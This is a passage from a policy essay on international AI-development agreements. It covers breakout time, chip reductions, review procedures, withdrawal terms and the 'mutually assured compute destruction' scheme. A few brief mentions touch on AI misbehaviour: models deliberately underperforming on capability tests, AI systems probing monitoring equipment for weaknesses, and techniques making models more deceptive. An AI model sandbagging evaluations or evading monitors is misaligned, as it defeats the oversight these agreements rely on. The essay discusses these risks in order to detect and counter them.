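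Davidson leans towards the opposite order, which would ban new chips and chip factories at first and let methods improve slowly. If that turned out to be too dangerous, governments could add chips later. Persuading everybody to scrap a huge build-up of chips would be much harder. The drawback is that new methods would help covert projects, though developers could favour methods that work only on very large clusters. The harm from the overhang also depends on what would have happened without an agreement. Someone who already expects a catastrophic intelligence explosion would see little added harm in a faster one, while someone who expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion would see much more harm in the build-up.

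An overhang is harmless while the limits hold. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that it produces a burst of progress only if a party suddenly escapes the limits and can then largely catch up with where it would have been. The party probably wouldn't catch up completely, because developers learn from each run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better for a laboratory that did a run of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. AI Impacts also prefers a gradually rising ceiling over one that expires on a fixed date, which would release the whole overhang at once. A rising ceiling makes sense while the permitted models are far from dangerous, but close to the dangerous capability it would use up the breakout time that the agreement was supposed to protect.

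For breakout time alone, the simplest remedy is to freeze the number of chips. With Gan's calibration, the follower would then take about 15 months to catch up instead of 12, because its chip count would also stay fixed during the catch-up, and that time would remain constant. The parties would give up the safer methods and the services that more chips could have provided, and would still have to deal with improvements in methods.

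### A review procedure

An agreement that does not freeze everything needs regular reviews to recalculate both breakout time and response time. Negotiators tend to concentrate on breakout time, but response time can change too, for instance when experienced inspectors leave or a standby data centre falls into disrepair.

| What to remeasure | How to measure it | What to change if it has cut the margin |
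|---|---|---|
| Declared chips and their growth | Inspectors' counts, checked against factory output | Freeze or cut the number of chips each party may hold |
| Hidden chips | A new estimate, with a range, from customs, customer and power records | Spend more on searches and tighten control of new chips |
| Efficiency of methods | Compute needed to train a small reference model to a fixed score | Reduce chip holdings, and the size of unmonitored clusters, in proportion |
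| Best available models, including open-weight ones | Private tests of dangerous abilities and of skill at AI research | Withdraw permitted models, restrict their use in AI research, or cut chips |
| Detection delay | Staged violations, in which a trusted team tries to hide a training run | Add inspectors, cameras or interviews at the sites that failed |
| Decision and restart time | Rehearsals that include leaders, and test restarts of idle equipment | Agree on responses in advance and keep staff and power on standby |

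Companies could manipulate some of these measurements. AI Futures Project proposes that governments measure capabilities and adjust companies' compute shares accordingly, but expects that companies might make their models do badly on purpose. Auditors could train a model briefly on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and review the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. The reference model can also give a wrong estimate, because some methods help mainly in very large runs. A small test would miss their effect, so the estimated breakout time would be too long.

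Which limit to tighten depends on what changed, but it will usually be the number of chips, because lowering the cap on training runs adds little breakout time. To offset better methods completely, the parties would have to keep the number of chips multiplied by efficiency constant. If efficiency rose 1.3-fold a year, they would have to give up 23 per cent of their chips each year, and if it tripled each year, they would have to give up two-thirds. Few governments would agree to give up two-thirds for long, so an agreement that leaves research unrestricted will probably lose breakout time whatever its chip rules are.

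Cuts also stop helping once a party's hidden chips could do the work alone. The forum post *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), which announced *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, at which the dangerous training run becomes too small to police. Each review should therefore compare the smallest cluster that could do the forbidden work in a given time with the smallest one inspectors could reliably find. Suppose that at signing the work would take 100,000 H100-equivalents running for a year, and inspectors can find clusters of 10,000. If efficiency triples every year, 10,000 will be enough to do the work in a year just over two years after signing. AI Impacts notes that any fixed limit also becomes harder to monitor as the world's total compute grows, because the same illegal run is a smaller share of it.

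The leader can slow diffusion unilaterally. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's knowledge lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Better security for weights and methods might therefore delay the follower more than another round of chip negotiations would, although it is less useful against a rival that depends mainly on its own research.

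How often to hold reviews depends on how quickly the margin is shrinking and how long a new limit takes to come into force. Suppose breakout time falls as in Gan's figures, from 12 months at signing to 10.25 after six months and 8.61 after a year, while response time stays at 9 months. The margin starts at three months and runs out between months 10 and 11, so an annual review would come one to two months too late.

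Even if the parties review the margin every three months, they would have to look ahead. If it takes six months to remove chips from use, a cut ordered in month 3 takes effect in month 9, just in time, but one ordered in month 6 takes effect in month 12, too late. The parties would therefore have to order the cut at their first review, when they still had more than two months of margin and nothing had visibly gone wrong. In general, they must order a cut at any review if waiting until the next one would let the margin run out before the cut could take effect. They should apply this rule using the shortest plausible breakout time and the longest plausible response time, since using the central estimates would lead them to wait longer.

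Recalculating the margin every three months is reasonable while methods and chips are changing as fast as they were in 2026. If both were frozen and the measurements had been stable for a couple of years, twice a year might be enough. A review should also take place within days if a training method leaks, a model above the permitted level is published, a large hidden cluster is discovered, or a party refuses to admit inspectors.

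The parties also need a way to decide how a new estimate of breakout time should change the limits. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A describes monitoring and mutual threats in detail but has no decision procedures. Without one, each review could turn into a new negotiation, and the party that benefited from the existing limits could delay a change until the margin was gone. The parties could instead agree at signing on a formula that automatically tightens chip limits when estimated breakout time falls below a set level, unless both sides vote to suspend the cut. Measurement errors would sometimes trigger cuts, and a government facing a large cut might leave the agreement instead. A maximum cut per review would make that less likely, but it would also limit how much lost breakout time each review could recover.

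The pause could also end earlier than planned. A leader certain to restart in six months has little to fear from a rival that needs seven months of cheating to catch up, even if inspectors never notice. This is a reason to agree on short, renewable pauses. But renewal without new evidence removes the protection, because a follower that has been cheating since the last renewal gets another six months to catch up.

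## Choosing the order of reductions so that the first mover is least exposed

When two rivals agree to give up several things in turn, one usually has to go first, and for a while it will have given up more than the other. Its risk depends on what it gives up first. A government that halts its training runs can restart them within days, so it has little to fear if its rival cheats. For the same reason, the halt does little to reassure the rival. If the government destroys its chips instead, it may need more than a year to build a dangerous model. That reassures the rival, but it leaves the government weak for just as long if the rival breaks the agreement.

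Designers cannot remove this conflict, because the same delay that reassures one side exposes the other. But they can order the reductions so that the first mover's exposure stays low until its rival has made a matching reduction. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

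### Five kinds of reduction compared

The times below follow from the earlier estimates for chips, models and methods.

| Step | Reconstitution time | How well a rival can verify it | Effect on the side that takes it | Effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping training runs | Hours to days | Well at declared sites with inspectors | Loses progress but can restart at once | Gains almost no extra time |
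| Sealing chips | Days in their racks, up to five months from storage | Well, as long as inspectors stay | Loses the chips' services and is exposed for up to a few months | Gains up to a few months, and a broken seal gives warning |
| Destroying chips | Several months to two years, or longer if factories close | Well for declared chips, poorly for hidden ones | Is exposed for a year or more and loses a large investment | Gains a year or more, unless there are many hidden chips |
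| Deleting a model | Months if the deletion was honest, hours if a copy survives | Very poorly | Is exposed only if it was honest | Cannot count on any delay |
| Banning research | Weeks to restart work, much longer to recover lost progress | Poorly for small teams | Falls further behind a cheat every month | Gains slowly, if the ban holds |

Caps are easy to verify where inspectors have full access. Choussat and Khoja compare hiding an unapproved training run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. Sealed chips are almost as easy to check, and returning them to use takes longer than lifting a cap. Sealing therefore reassures the rival more than a cap does, but it moderately increases the first mover's risk.

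Deletion is the worst of the five reductions because it exposes only an honest party. The two sides could instead lock the weights in a jointly guarded store. Either side could still keep hidden copies, as it could with deletion, but an honest party could recover its model in days instead of months.

A research ban is hard to reverse fully. A government could call its scientists back within weeks, but it would still lack the discoveries they would have made during the ban. If a cheat's methods became three times as efficient each year while the other side's did not improve, the cheat's methods would be 1.7 times as efficient as the other side's after six months. Restarting the laboratories would stop the gap from growing but would not close it.

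### A worked example

Suppose the first mover would need two months to detect a breach and one month to decide what to do, and its rival could break out in eight months. The first mover would then be exposed unless it could restore whatever it had given up in the remaining five months.

The last column of the table shows the chance that the response comes too late, given the same ranges of error in the estimates as before (a factor of two for response time and three for breakout time).

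| Step by the first mover | Time to restore (months) | Response time | Rival's breakout time | Result | Chance of responding too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting training runs | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 4.5 months to spare | 15 per cent |
| Sealing chips | 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 months to spare | 36 per cent |
| Deleting a model | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 month to spare | 43 per cent |
| Destroying chips alone | 12 | 15 | 8 | 7 months' exposure | 79 per cent |
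| Destroying chips when the rival does too | 12 | 15 | 20 | 5 months to spare | 36 per cent |

On the central estimates, a party could halt its runs, seal its chips or delete a model before its rival had done anything, but the margin for deletion is so thin that the chance of being in time is not much better than even. A wider margin in months is not always safer. Joint destruction leaves five months to spare and sealing leaves only two, yet the chance of being late is the same, because the breakout time is a third longer than the response time in both cases and errors grow with the length of the estimate.

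Steps that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A party that has sealed its chips and deleted its model must recover the chips, which takes three months, before it can retrain the model, which takes seven. Its response time is therefore ten months, and a rival that can break out in eight leaves it exposed for two. If the rival had first sealed its own chips, and also needed three months to recover them, its breakout time would be 11 months and the party could delete its model without being exposed.

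The least reliable figure in the table is the breakout time of 20 months after joint destruction. It holds only if the rival spends 12 months replacing all its chips before starting eight months of work. A rival that was really cheating would start as soon as the first chips arrived. If deliveries were spread evenly over the 12 months, the rival would finish after about 14 months, one month before the first mover had replaced all its chips. The first mover would have more than nine-tenths of its chips back by then, so it would not be helpless, but it would no longer have a comfortable margin.

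### Rules for the order

These results support starting with the steps that are easiest to undo. Either side could halt its training runs first without much risk, and inspectors could learn their work while both sides still had their chips.

But reversible steps are a poor place to stop, because a halt leaves each side only two weeks further from a breakout. If both sides keep buying chips, the time to react also shrinks, as Gan's catch-up times showed. Governments that find a halt tolerable may be tempted to go no further, so the negotiators should agree on the date of the next step before the first one begins.

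For irreversible steps, the example suggests acting simultaneously, in small slices. Suppose the time needed to replace destroyed chips is proportional to the share destroyed, and that the rival's breakout time rises in proportion too, from 8 months to 20. If the sides take turns and one is ahead of the other by a share s of its chips, its margin in months is

5 − 12s.

The side that goes first has two months to spare with slices of a quarter and nearly four with slices of a tenth, but it is exposed with slices larger than five-twelfths. For a given slice size, the margin is the same in every round because each completed round lengthens both sides' times equally.

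Small slices also provide even less reassurance than this formula suggests. A rival that had lost a quarter of its chips could start work at once with the other three-quarters. If it could replace the missing chips evenly over three months, it would break out only about 11 days later than if it had kept them all. If it could get no new chips, the same cut would delay breakout by nearly three months. Closing off the supply first therefore makes each slice delay breakout by much longer. But it also prevents the side that went first from replacing its own losses, so both sides should then destroy chips at the same time.

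Each side could move its chips into sealed storage under the other's inspectors, and then both could destroy matching lots on the same day. If one side failed to appear, the other could stop, having lost at most one lot. This would not work for models, because one side cannot give up a model in parts and the other cannot confirm its deletion.

Negotiators should also size cuts by their effect on breakout time. Equal cuts can change the two sides' breakout times by very different amounts, even though they are easy to count and sound fair. Forethought puts the American and Chinese shares of the world's compute before Plan A at 80 and 8 per cent. Suppose that, at the same ratio, the leader has 10 million chips and the follower has 1 million, and that the forbidden project takes 60 million chip-months. With no new or hidden chips, the leader could finish in six months and the follower in five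 years. If each scrapped half a million chips, the leader's breakout time would rise by about ten days and the follower's by five years.

If the aim is for both to need at least two years to break out, each may keep 2.5 million chips. The leader would have to give up three-quarters of its stock and the follower nothing, so applying the rule strictly may produce an agreement that no leader would sign. The follower could offer something else in return, such as admitting inspectors earlier or to more sites. That would help the leader detect violations sooner, which would give it some safety in exchange for its chips.

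The calculation also assumes that both sides have equally good methods. A leader with better methods needs fewer chips to do the same work, so equal breakout times would leave it with fewer chips than the follower. But each side only needs the other's breakout time to be longer than its own response time, so the two breakout times can differ and there is some room to bargain.

### What the leader and the follower each risk

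In the worked example, suppose the leader has the eight-month breakout time and the follower, six months behind, would need 14 months to break out. If the follower moves first, it has five months to restore what it gave up. If the leader moves first, it has 11 months. The leader could seal its chips and delete its best model, which together take seven months to reverse, with four months to spare. Only destroying its chips would leave it exposed, by one month.

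The leader is therefore the better first mover, provided that the follower has agreed to stop where it is. If the leader pauses alone, the follower can keep catching up without breaking any agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. It expects an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, to last until the next closest developer caught up, probably a couple of years later.

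In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that Americans overrate this danger, and that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the false Cold War belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. If Vagle is right, the follower's breakout time is longer than American officials assume, and the leader can make deeper reductions before the follower makes its own. But a government that relies on a reassuring estimate of its rival will want to be able to reverse course if the estimate proves wrong, which is another reason to begin with reversible steps.

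The main danger for the follower may be a successful agreement, because a freeze at current levels would preserve the leader's advantage for as long as both sides complied. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that puts it permanently in second place. Another essay by the two, in Lawfare, gives as a reason that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out against an opponent whose AI had made it militarily unassailable.

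Salib and Goldstein conclude that the United States should be prepared to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to get a mutual deal. Such a threat gives China a stronger reason to agree, since it could end up further behind without an agreement than with one. It could also confirm the suspicion of some in Beijing that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has given this warning. Thorbecke therefore wants to keep the talks separate from the rest of the economic contest, which would rule out most threats of this kind.

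The order of reductions depends partly on whether a freeze would leave China behind permanently. China might accept being behind for two years if the agreement also scheduled American cuts that narrowed the gap. Those cuts would have to be hard to cancel, or China would be giving up its chance to catch up in exchange for a promise. This is Powell's commitment problem again, but here the weaker side worries about being held down. One remedy is for the United States to put the chips it has promised to scrap into sealed storage at the start, under Chinese inspection. It could take them back if China cheated, but China would know it had done so.

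Narrowing the gap is risky for the leader even if nobody cheats. Plan A would narrow it in both chips and methods. Davidson worries that if the deal then broke down, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today, and that its victory could end in a single global dictator. Davidson calls this far from decisive, arguing that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. Readers who weigh those two dangers differently will disagree about how far the leader should let the follower catch up.

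### The stages in one draft agreement

The November 2025 draft treaty has a plan in six stages, which its drafters call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It begins with measures that cost neither side any chips or models:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries start tracking chips and research, make limited declarations about them, and begin work on verification.
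2. They set up secure channels between senior officials. Each year they confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems, including what those systems can do and where the data centres are, but not the weights or algorithms. They also notify each other before large training runs and deployments.
3. They negotiate the limits themselves: the ban on large training runs, the gathering of chips into monitored sites, and restrictions on research. They test ways of verifying how chips are being used.
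4. The agreement takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe, on preventing its misuse, and on the economic and political upheaval it might cause.
6. The world puts those solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely.

The first three stages follow the logic of the worked example. Neither side has yet given up anything it would need to restore, and the declarations and tests should make later breaches quicker to detect. If detection took one month instead of two, every margin in the example would grow by a month. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, makes a similar case for starting with verification. It argues that verification could expand the scope for cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the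 other is keeping its commitments.

Both countries could keep training larger models during those three stages, since they only have to give notice. The drafters warn that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely chips are to spread and AI is to start speeding up its own development. After three years of confidence-building, the inspectors could be excellent, but a model might already exist that is too dangerous for inspections to contain. A temporary halt on the largest runs, which either side could reverse within days, would fit into the first or second stage and remove much of this risk.

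The plan also puts nearly all the reductions into the fourth stage without setting the order in which the parties should make them. One country's chips could come under monitoring weeks before the other's, and the research restrictions could break up one side's teams while the other's were still working. Most of the exposure would arise in that stage, so it needs its own timetable.

### Limiting hardware before software

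Designers also have to decide whether to restrain chips or methods first. Davidson would freeze chips first and let methods improve slowly, because a build-up of chips is so hard to undo. This order would also give governments time to find out whether they could destroy a violator's chips quickly and reliably, whether they could eliminate covert projects, and whether developers could design methods that are useless to a thief with few chips. If the answers are bad, the world will be much better off without the extra chips.

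The first mover's exposure is another reason to start with a freeze on new chips. A freeze takes away nothing that either side already has, and it stops breakout time from shrinking as chips accumulate. Other governments can also watch factories far more easily than they can watch researchers. Few other steps are both low in risk and fairly easy to verify.

However, Davidson's comparison of what can be reversed is incomplete. While governments postpone a decision about chips, researchers may discover methods that governments cannot take back. If methods advanced too far, governments could compensate only by cutting chips, the painful step this order was meant to avoid. Increasing compute would also take a while, as Davidson accepts. The argument therefore works best if software progress really is slow in the first phase and governments can stop it.

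The leader and the follower would probably disagree about this order too. With the shares above, a chip freeze would keep the American advantage at ten to one, whereas Plan A's build-up would reduce it to less than two to one. The United States would find a freeze safer, but China would see it as the permanent second place that Salib expects it to reject. Both might accept a freeze that at first applied only to the leader, or a higher ceiling for the follower. Either would let the follower's breakout time fall, so the leader would need to know by how much before agreeing.

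### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic took a unilateral step of this kind in late 2026, when it delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the announcement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. No safety incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

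The delay is very easy to reverse, because Anthropic keeps its chips, staff and models and can start the run whenever it likes. The company is therefore barely exposed. The delay also does little to postpone danger, because Anthropic's other research and development continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an AI Futures Project forecast that it moves back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

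Outsiders also have trouble verifying the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training a set of models and be using the time for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be egregious, and that someone inside would report it. That is a reasonable argument for believing one company's announcement, but a foreign government would want inspectors to confirm the pause.

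Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period under which it will not use a new frontier model to improve later ones until 14 days have passed. This step is smaller, but it recurs with every model. Lifland expects that keeping it up while AI increasingly automates its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would have a limited effect because researchers could keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. For someone designing such limits, a modest delay on every new model seems more useful than a single longer one.

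The better security could matter more than the six weeks, because slowing a rival that relies on copying would let Anthropic or its government make a larger reduction later. Such security work fits well at the start of any sequence, since it lengthens the rival's breakout time without weakening the side that does it.

Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations then failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The dispute is partly about how long the leader could safely wait for an answer. A pause of a month or two would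 use up only part of a 6-to-12-month lead, so the leader could safely offer it first. A year-long pause would use up the whole lead, so it would be safe only if China had agreed to stop as well.

### Schelling's rearmament race

In a 2009 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling doubted that states would be safer after giving up their last nuclear weapons. As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he predicted that the United States, Russia, China and perhaps a dozen other countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild their weapons, hold drills, and pick one another's nuclear facilities as targets. He expected the urge to strike first to dominate in every crisis, because whoever rebuilt the first few weapons could use them to coerce the others.

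Even if no government wants a war, each has a reason to start rebuilding first if it merely suspects that the others will start as soon as a conflict looks likely. Its preparations then give the others the same reason.

Some supporters of nuclear abolition see states' ability to rearm as a deterrent. Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition*, as summarised in a letter in The New York Review of Books, that nuclear weapons could go on deterring attack after they were eliminated, because the knowledge of how to make them would remain. A state tempted to rearm would expect its rivals to do the same and would gain no lasting advantage. A Hudson Institute paper finds the approach worth considering for at least some of the problems of deterring breakout from an abolition agreement.

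Whether the ability to rearm deters or encourages cheating depends on how long rebuilding takes compared with the time the other side needs to notice and decide how to respond. With equal capabilities, the cheat's head start is the detection delay plus the decision delay, or three months in the worked example. If both sides could rebuild in two months, the cheat would finish before the other side began, and Schelling's fears would be justified. If both needed 20 months, the other side would start rebuilding 17 months before the cheat finished, and could use that time to impose sanctions or attack the cheat's rebuilding work. A government considering a breakout would then know that its plans would probably become public long before they succeeded.

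Slow rebuilding does not eliminate the head start, and the responder in the worked example is less secure than "no exposure" might suggest. After joint destruction, the responder has its chips back by month 15, but it would still need eight months of work to match what the cheat achieves in month 20, so it would finish three months late, in month 23. If the first few weeks with a dangerous model would be decisive, as Schelling thought the first few bombs would be, the responder has to stop the cheat because it cannot catch up in time.

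Equal rebuilding speed is also fragile, because a party with a hidden stock can rebuild faster than everyone else. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replied to Schelling that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough nuclear material to stay close to a weapon. A government would also have to protect such material from thieves, and visible guards and fences could reveal it. Copied AI models and stored chips, by contrast, are both easy to hide. Slow and equal rebuilding is thus a sensible aim for chips and factories, but designers should not assume it for models.

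Schelling's warning also applies to the advice to keep staff and power on standby for a quick response to a breach. A standby data centre shortens its owner's response time and breakout time by the same amount, and a rival watching a test restart cannot tell whether the owner is preparing to respond or to break out. Brookings (2012), in a sceptical study of nuclear abolition, called for clear rules on when major powers might rearm after a violation. Similar rules for AI could specify which sites each side may keep ready and who must be present at a test. Faster detection and decisions are safer kinds of readiness because they shorten a party's response time without bringing it closer to the forbidden capability.

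## Planning for withdrawal and collapse

An agreement to limit AI may end because its term runs out, a party lawfully withdraws, or a party breaks it and the others abandon it. Each side's position then depends on what it gave up and what it built while the agreement lasted. If one side has destroyed its chips and the other has only sealed them, the side with sealed chips can start racing many months earlier. A government that foresees this has a reason to leave early or to hide some chips as insurance. An agreement should therefore specify from the start what each side will hold when it ends and how both sides will get back to those holdings.

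### How existing treaties let states leave

In July 2026, Finke surveyed the exit rules of eight international agreements on weapons and the environment. None defines a measure of success that would allow the treaty to end once it was met. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave. START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years and could then continue for another five. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Washington Naval Treaty, after a minimum term of about 14 years, required two years' notice but no reason, and one party's notice ended the treaty for everyone. The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed, requires a year's notice and keeps a departing state bound while it is at war.

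States have used withdrawal clauses in ways their partners disliked. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended it before the notice period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

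Even without a withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave a treaty if all the others consent, if the right to leave is implicit in the treaty, or in some cases if circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks an AI agreement could meet the last condition if a country outside it had a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

Finke's recommendation assumes that the NATO countries and China cap the size of training runs, that some less advanced countries stay out, and that nobody can switch off anyone else's chips. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could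 withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice.

A fixed term is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it ends on a set date whether or not advanced AI has become safe to build. Finke also expects that developers who doubt the agreement will be renewed will spend its last months preparing to race. The renewal rule makes this worse, because an extension needs agreement and a government that wants to race can refuse. A safer rule would keep the limits in force for a further period unless the parties agreed to lift them, but some governments would not sign an agreement they could not be sure of leaving.

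### How much notice to require

Finke derives the four-month notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be free of their own limits before the data centre is finished. The fastest known build of a large data centre took about four months, so the notice period should be no longer than that. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 international agreements Koremenos and Nau analysed, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

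The right length for the notice period depends on the threat from countries outside the agreement. If every country that could build advanced AI had joined, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. If members could monitor or prevent an outsider's build-up, they could allow a longer notice period. But if the agreement tightened its cap over time, as it would have to when methods improved, an outsider could match the cap with a smaller data centre that took less time to build, so four months would be too long.

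The members that stay have the opposite concern, because they need enough notice to restore what they gave up. A lawful withdrawal removes the detection delay and gives them n months in which the departing party still has to comply. With L for the time they need to decide on a response, C for their reconstitution time and T for the departing party's breakout time, they are safe if

L + C < n + T.

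The notice must therefore be longer than L + C − T. The table applies this to the reconstitution times from the earlier worked example, allowing one month for the decision.

| What the remaining party has to restore | Decision plus restoration | Notice needed if the departing party can break out in 8 months | Notice needed if it can break out in 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed chips | 4 months | None | 3 months |
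| A deleted model | 5 months | None | 4 months |
| Destroyed chips | 13 months | 5 months | 12 months |

Four months is enough time to bring sealed chips back into use, but barely enough to replace a deleted model. A party that has destroyed its chips may need a year, three times as long as Finke's outsider allows. Negotiators who want chips destroyed therefore have to bring potential outsiders into the agreement first, or make sure that all parties destroy theirs together, which lengthens T.

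The calculation assumes that the departing party complies until its last day. Inspectors should stay until then, and the other parties should be free to start unsealing their chips as soon as they receive the notice. A government that plans a surprise breakout will give no notice. In Finke's scenario, little except damage to its reputation would stop it.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

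The AI Futures Project designed its Plan A to survive a more hostile ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Chips would accumulate during that decade, so a collapse would release a large compute overhang. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explained how it addresses this danger.

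The aim is to make sure that the new chips do not outlast the agreement. The plan calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, and it would work as follows:

1. Each country keeps a stock of chips in "cold storage", which the other side does not threaten. The stocks match what countries had before the deal. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought gives the shares as 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else.
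2. Each side builds its new data centres within the other's reach. The American ones go to Mongolia, on China's border, and the Chinese ones go to Canada.
3. The chips in those data centres run only while they keep receiving encrypted permission signals from the rival country.
4. Companies publish what they do in their research data centres, so that each side can see whether the other is keeping to the deal.
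5. If one side starts an intelligence explosion or stops sharing information, or if a war breaks out for some other reason, the other side can stop sending signals and seize the data centres on its doorstep. Kokotajlo presumes that the staff would destroy the chips to keep them from being captured.
6. The side that has lost its data centres does the same to its rival, and both fall back on their cold storage.

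Placing the data centres abroad is meant to keep their destruction from starting a war. China could destroy data centres in Northern Virginia only by firing missiles at the outskirts of Washington, whereas its troops could take a site in Mongolia with few deaths. Another concern is that the owner might manage to defend sites far from the rival, or the rival might decide that attacking them was not worth the trouble. The signals and the locations back each other up, since an owner might find a way around the lock but could not move a data centre.

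Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes the scheme as a version of mutual assured AI malfunction, an earlier proposal in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. It also quotes a reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada is an easy target for the United States. Kokotajlo replies that another country could take Canada's place. Host countries would get money and a say in how AI develops, because they too could destroy the chips in their territory. That would probably attract some governments, but it increases the number of people who could bring down the arrangement.

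### Detecting a violation and stopping the chips in time

The threat of a response is useless if the violator completes an intelligence explosion before anyone reacts. On Davidson's figures for the overhang, a three-day delay would last a fifth as long as an intelligence explosion in 2033 and longer than an entire one in 2040. The violator might also have millions of expert-level AI systems searching the monitoring equipment for weaknesses. Davidson proposes safeguards that would stop AI systems everywhere from doing this, but concedes that engineers trying to strengthen the equipment have to look for the same weaknesses.

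To address the problem of delay, Kokotajlo proposes publishing research logs in real time. If auditors visit once a month, a company has a month to misbehave between visits, and the auditors may mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. If the logs are public, rival companies will read them too, and they have every reason to complain. This should work well against a company that openly does something alarming, but much less well against a government that has tampered with the monitoring, which is the case Davidson considers.

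Somebody must also decide whether the logs show a violation. In a discussion under the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other has this ability. The evidence of a dangerous AI project would be the opinion of experts who often disagree. In a hypothetical case described by a commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040*, an Indian company publishes an incomplete account of a new technique, and competitors copy it before the American regulator makes any progress with its Indian counterpart. A month later, researchers report that the technique may be making models more deceptive, and the regulator takes another month to reach the President. Delays of that length are ordinary in government, but the plan would need a decision within days or hours.

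Once a government had decided to stop the chips, it could do so quickly by withholding the signals. If each signal lasted an hour, the chips would stop within an hour. But a broken connection could then also halt every business that depended on the chips, so the parties would be tempted to make each signal last longer.

The violator might have secretly disabled the locks. It could then disrupt the other side's armed forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. To slow such an operation, Davidson suggests barring each country's military from the area around its own sites. If Europe caught up as a third major power, it would presumably put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the ones within Chinese reach, but China and Europe could decide to race together.

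Destroying the data centres would achieve little if the violator could soon replace them. In Plan A, robots could build chip factories quickly by the 2030s, so the other side would have to destroy the violator's factories and robots as well. The plan puts each side's factories and robots in special zones that its rival can easily attack. Davidson points out that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

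### Whether the wronged side would carry out the threat

Davidson worries most that a government able to carry out the threat would choose not to. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here, the same fear would discourage the wronged side from punishing the violator, because it would lose its own data centres too.

If carrying out the threat would cost a government a third of everything it values but remove all risk of an AI catastrophe, it would be worth doing only for a government that put the risk from joining the race above one in three. A leader who put it at 10 per cent would race. Companies would also lobby hard against destruction. Davidson notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips when far less was at stake.

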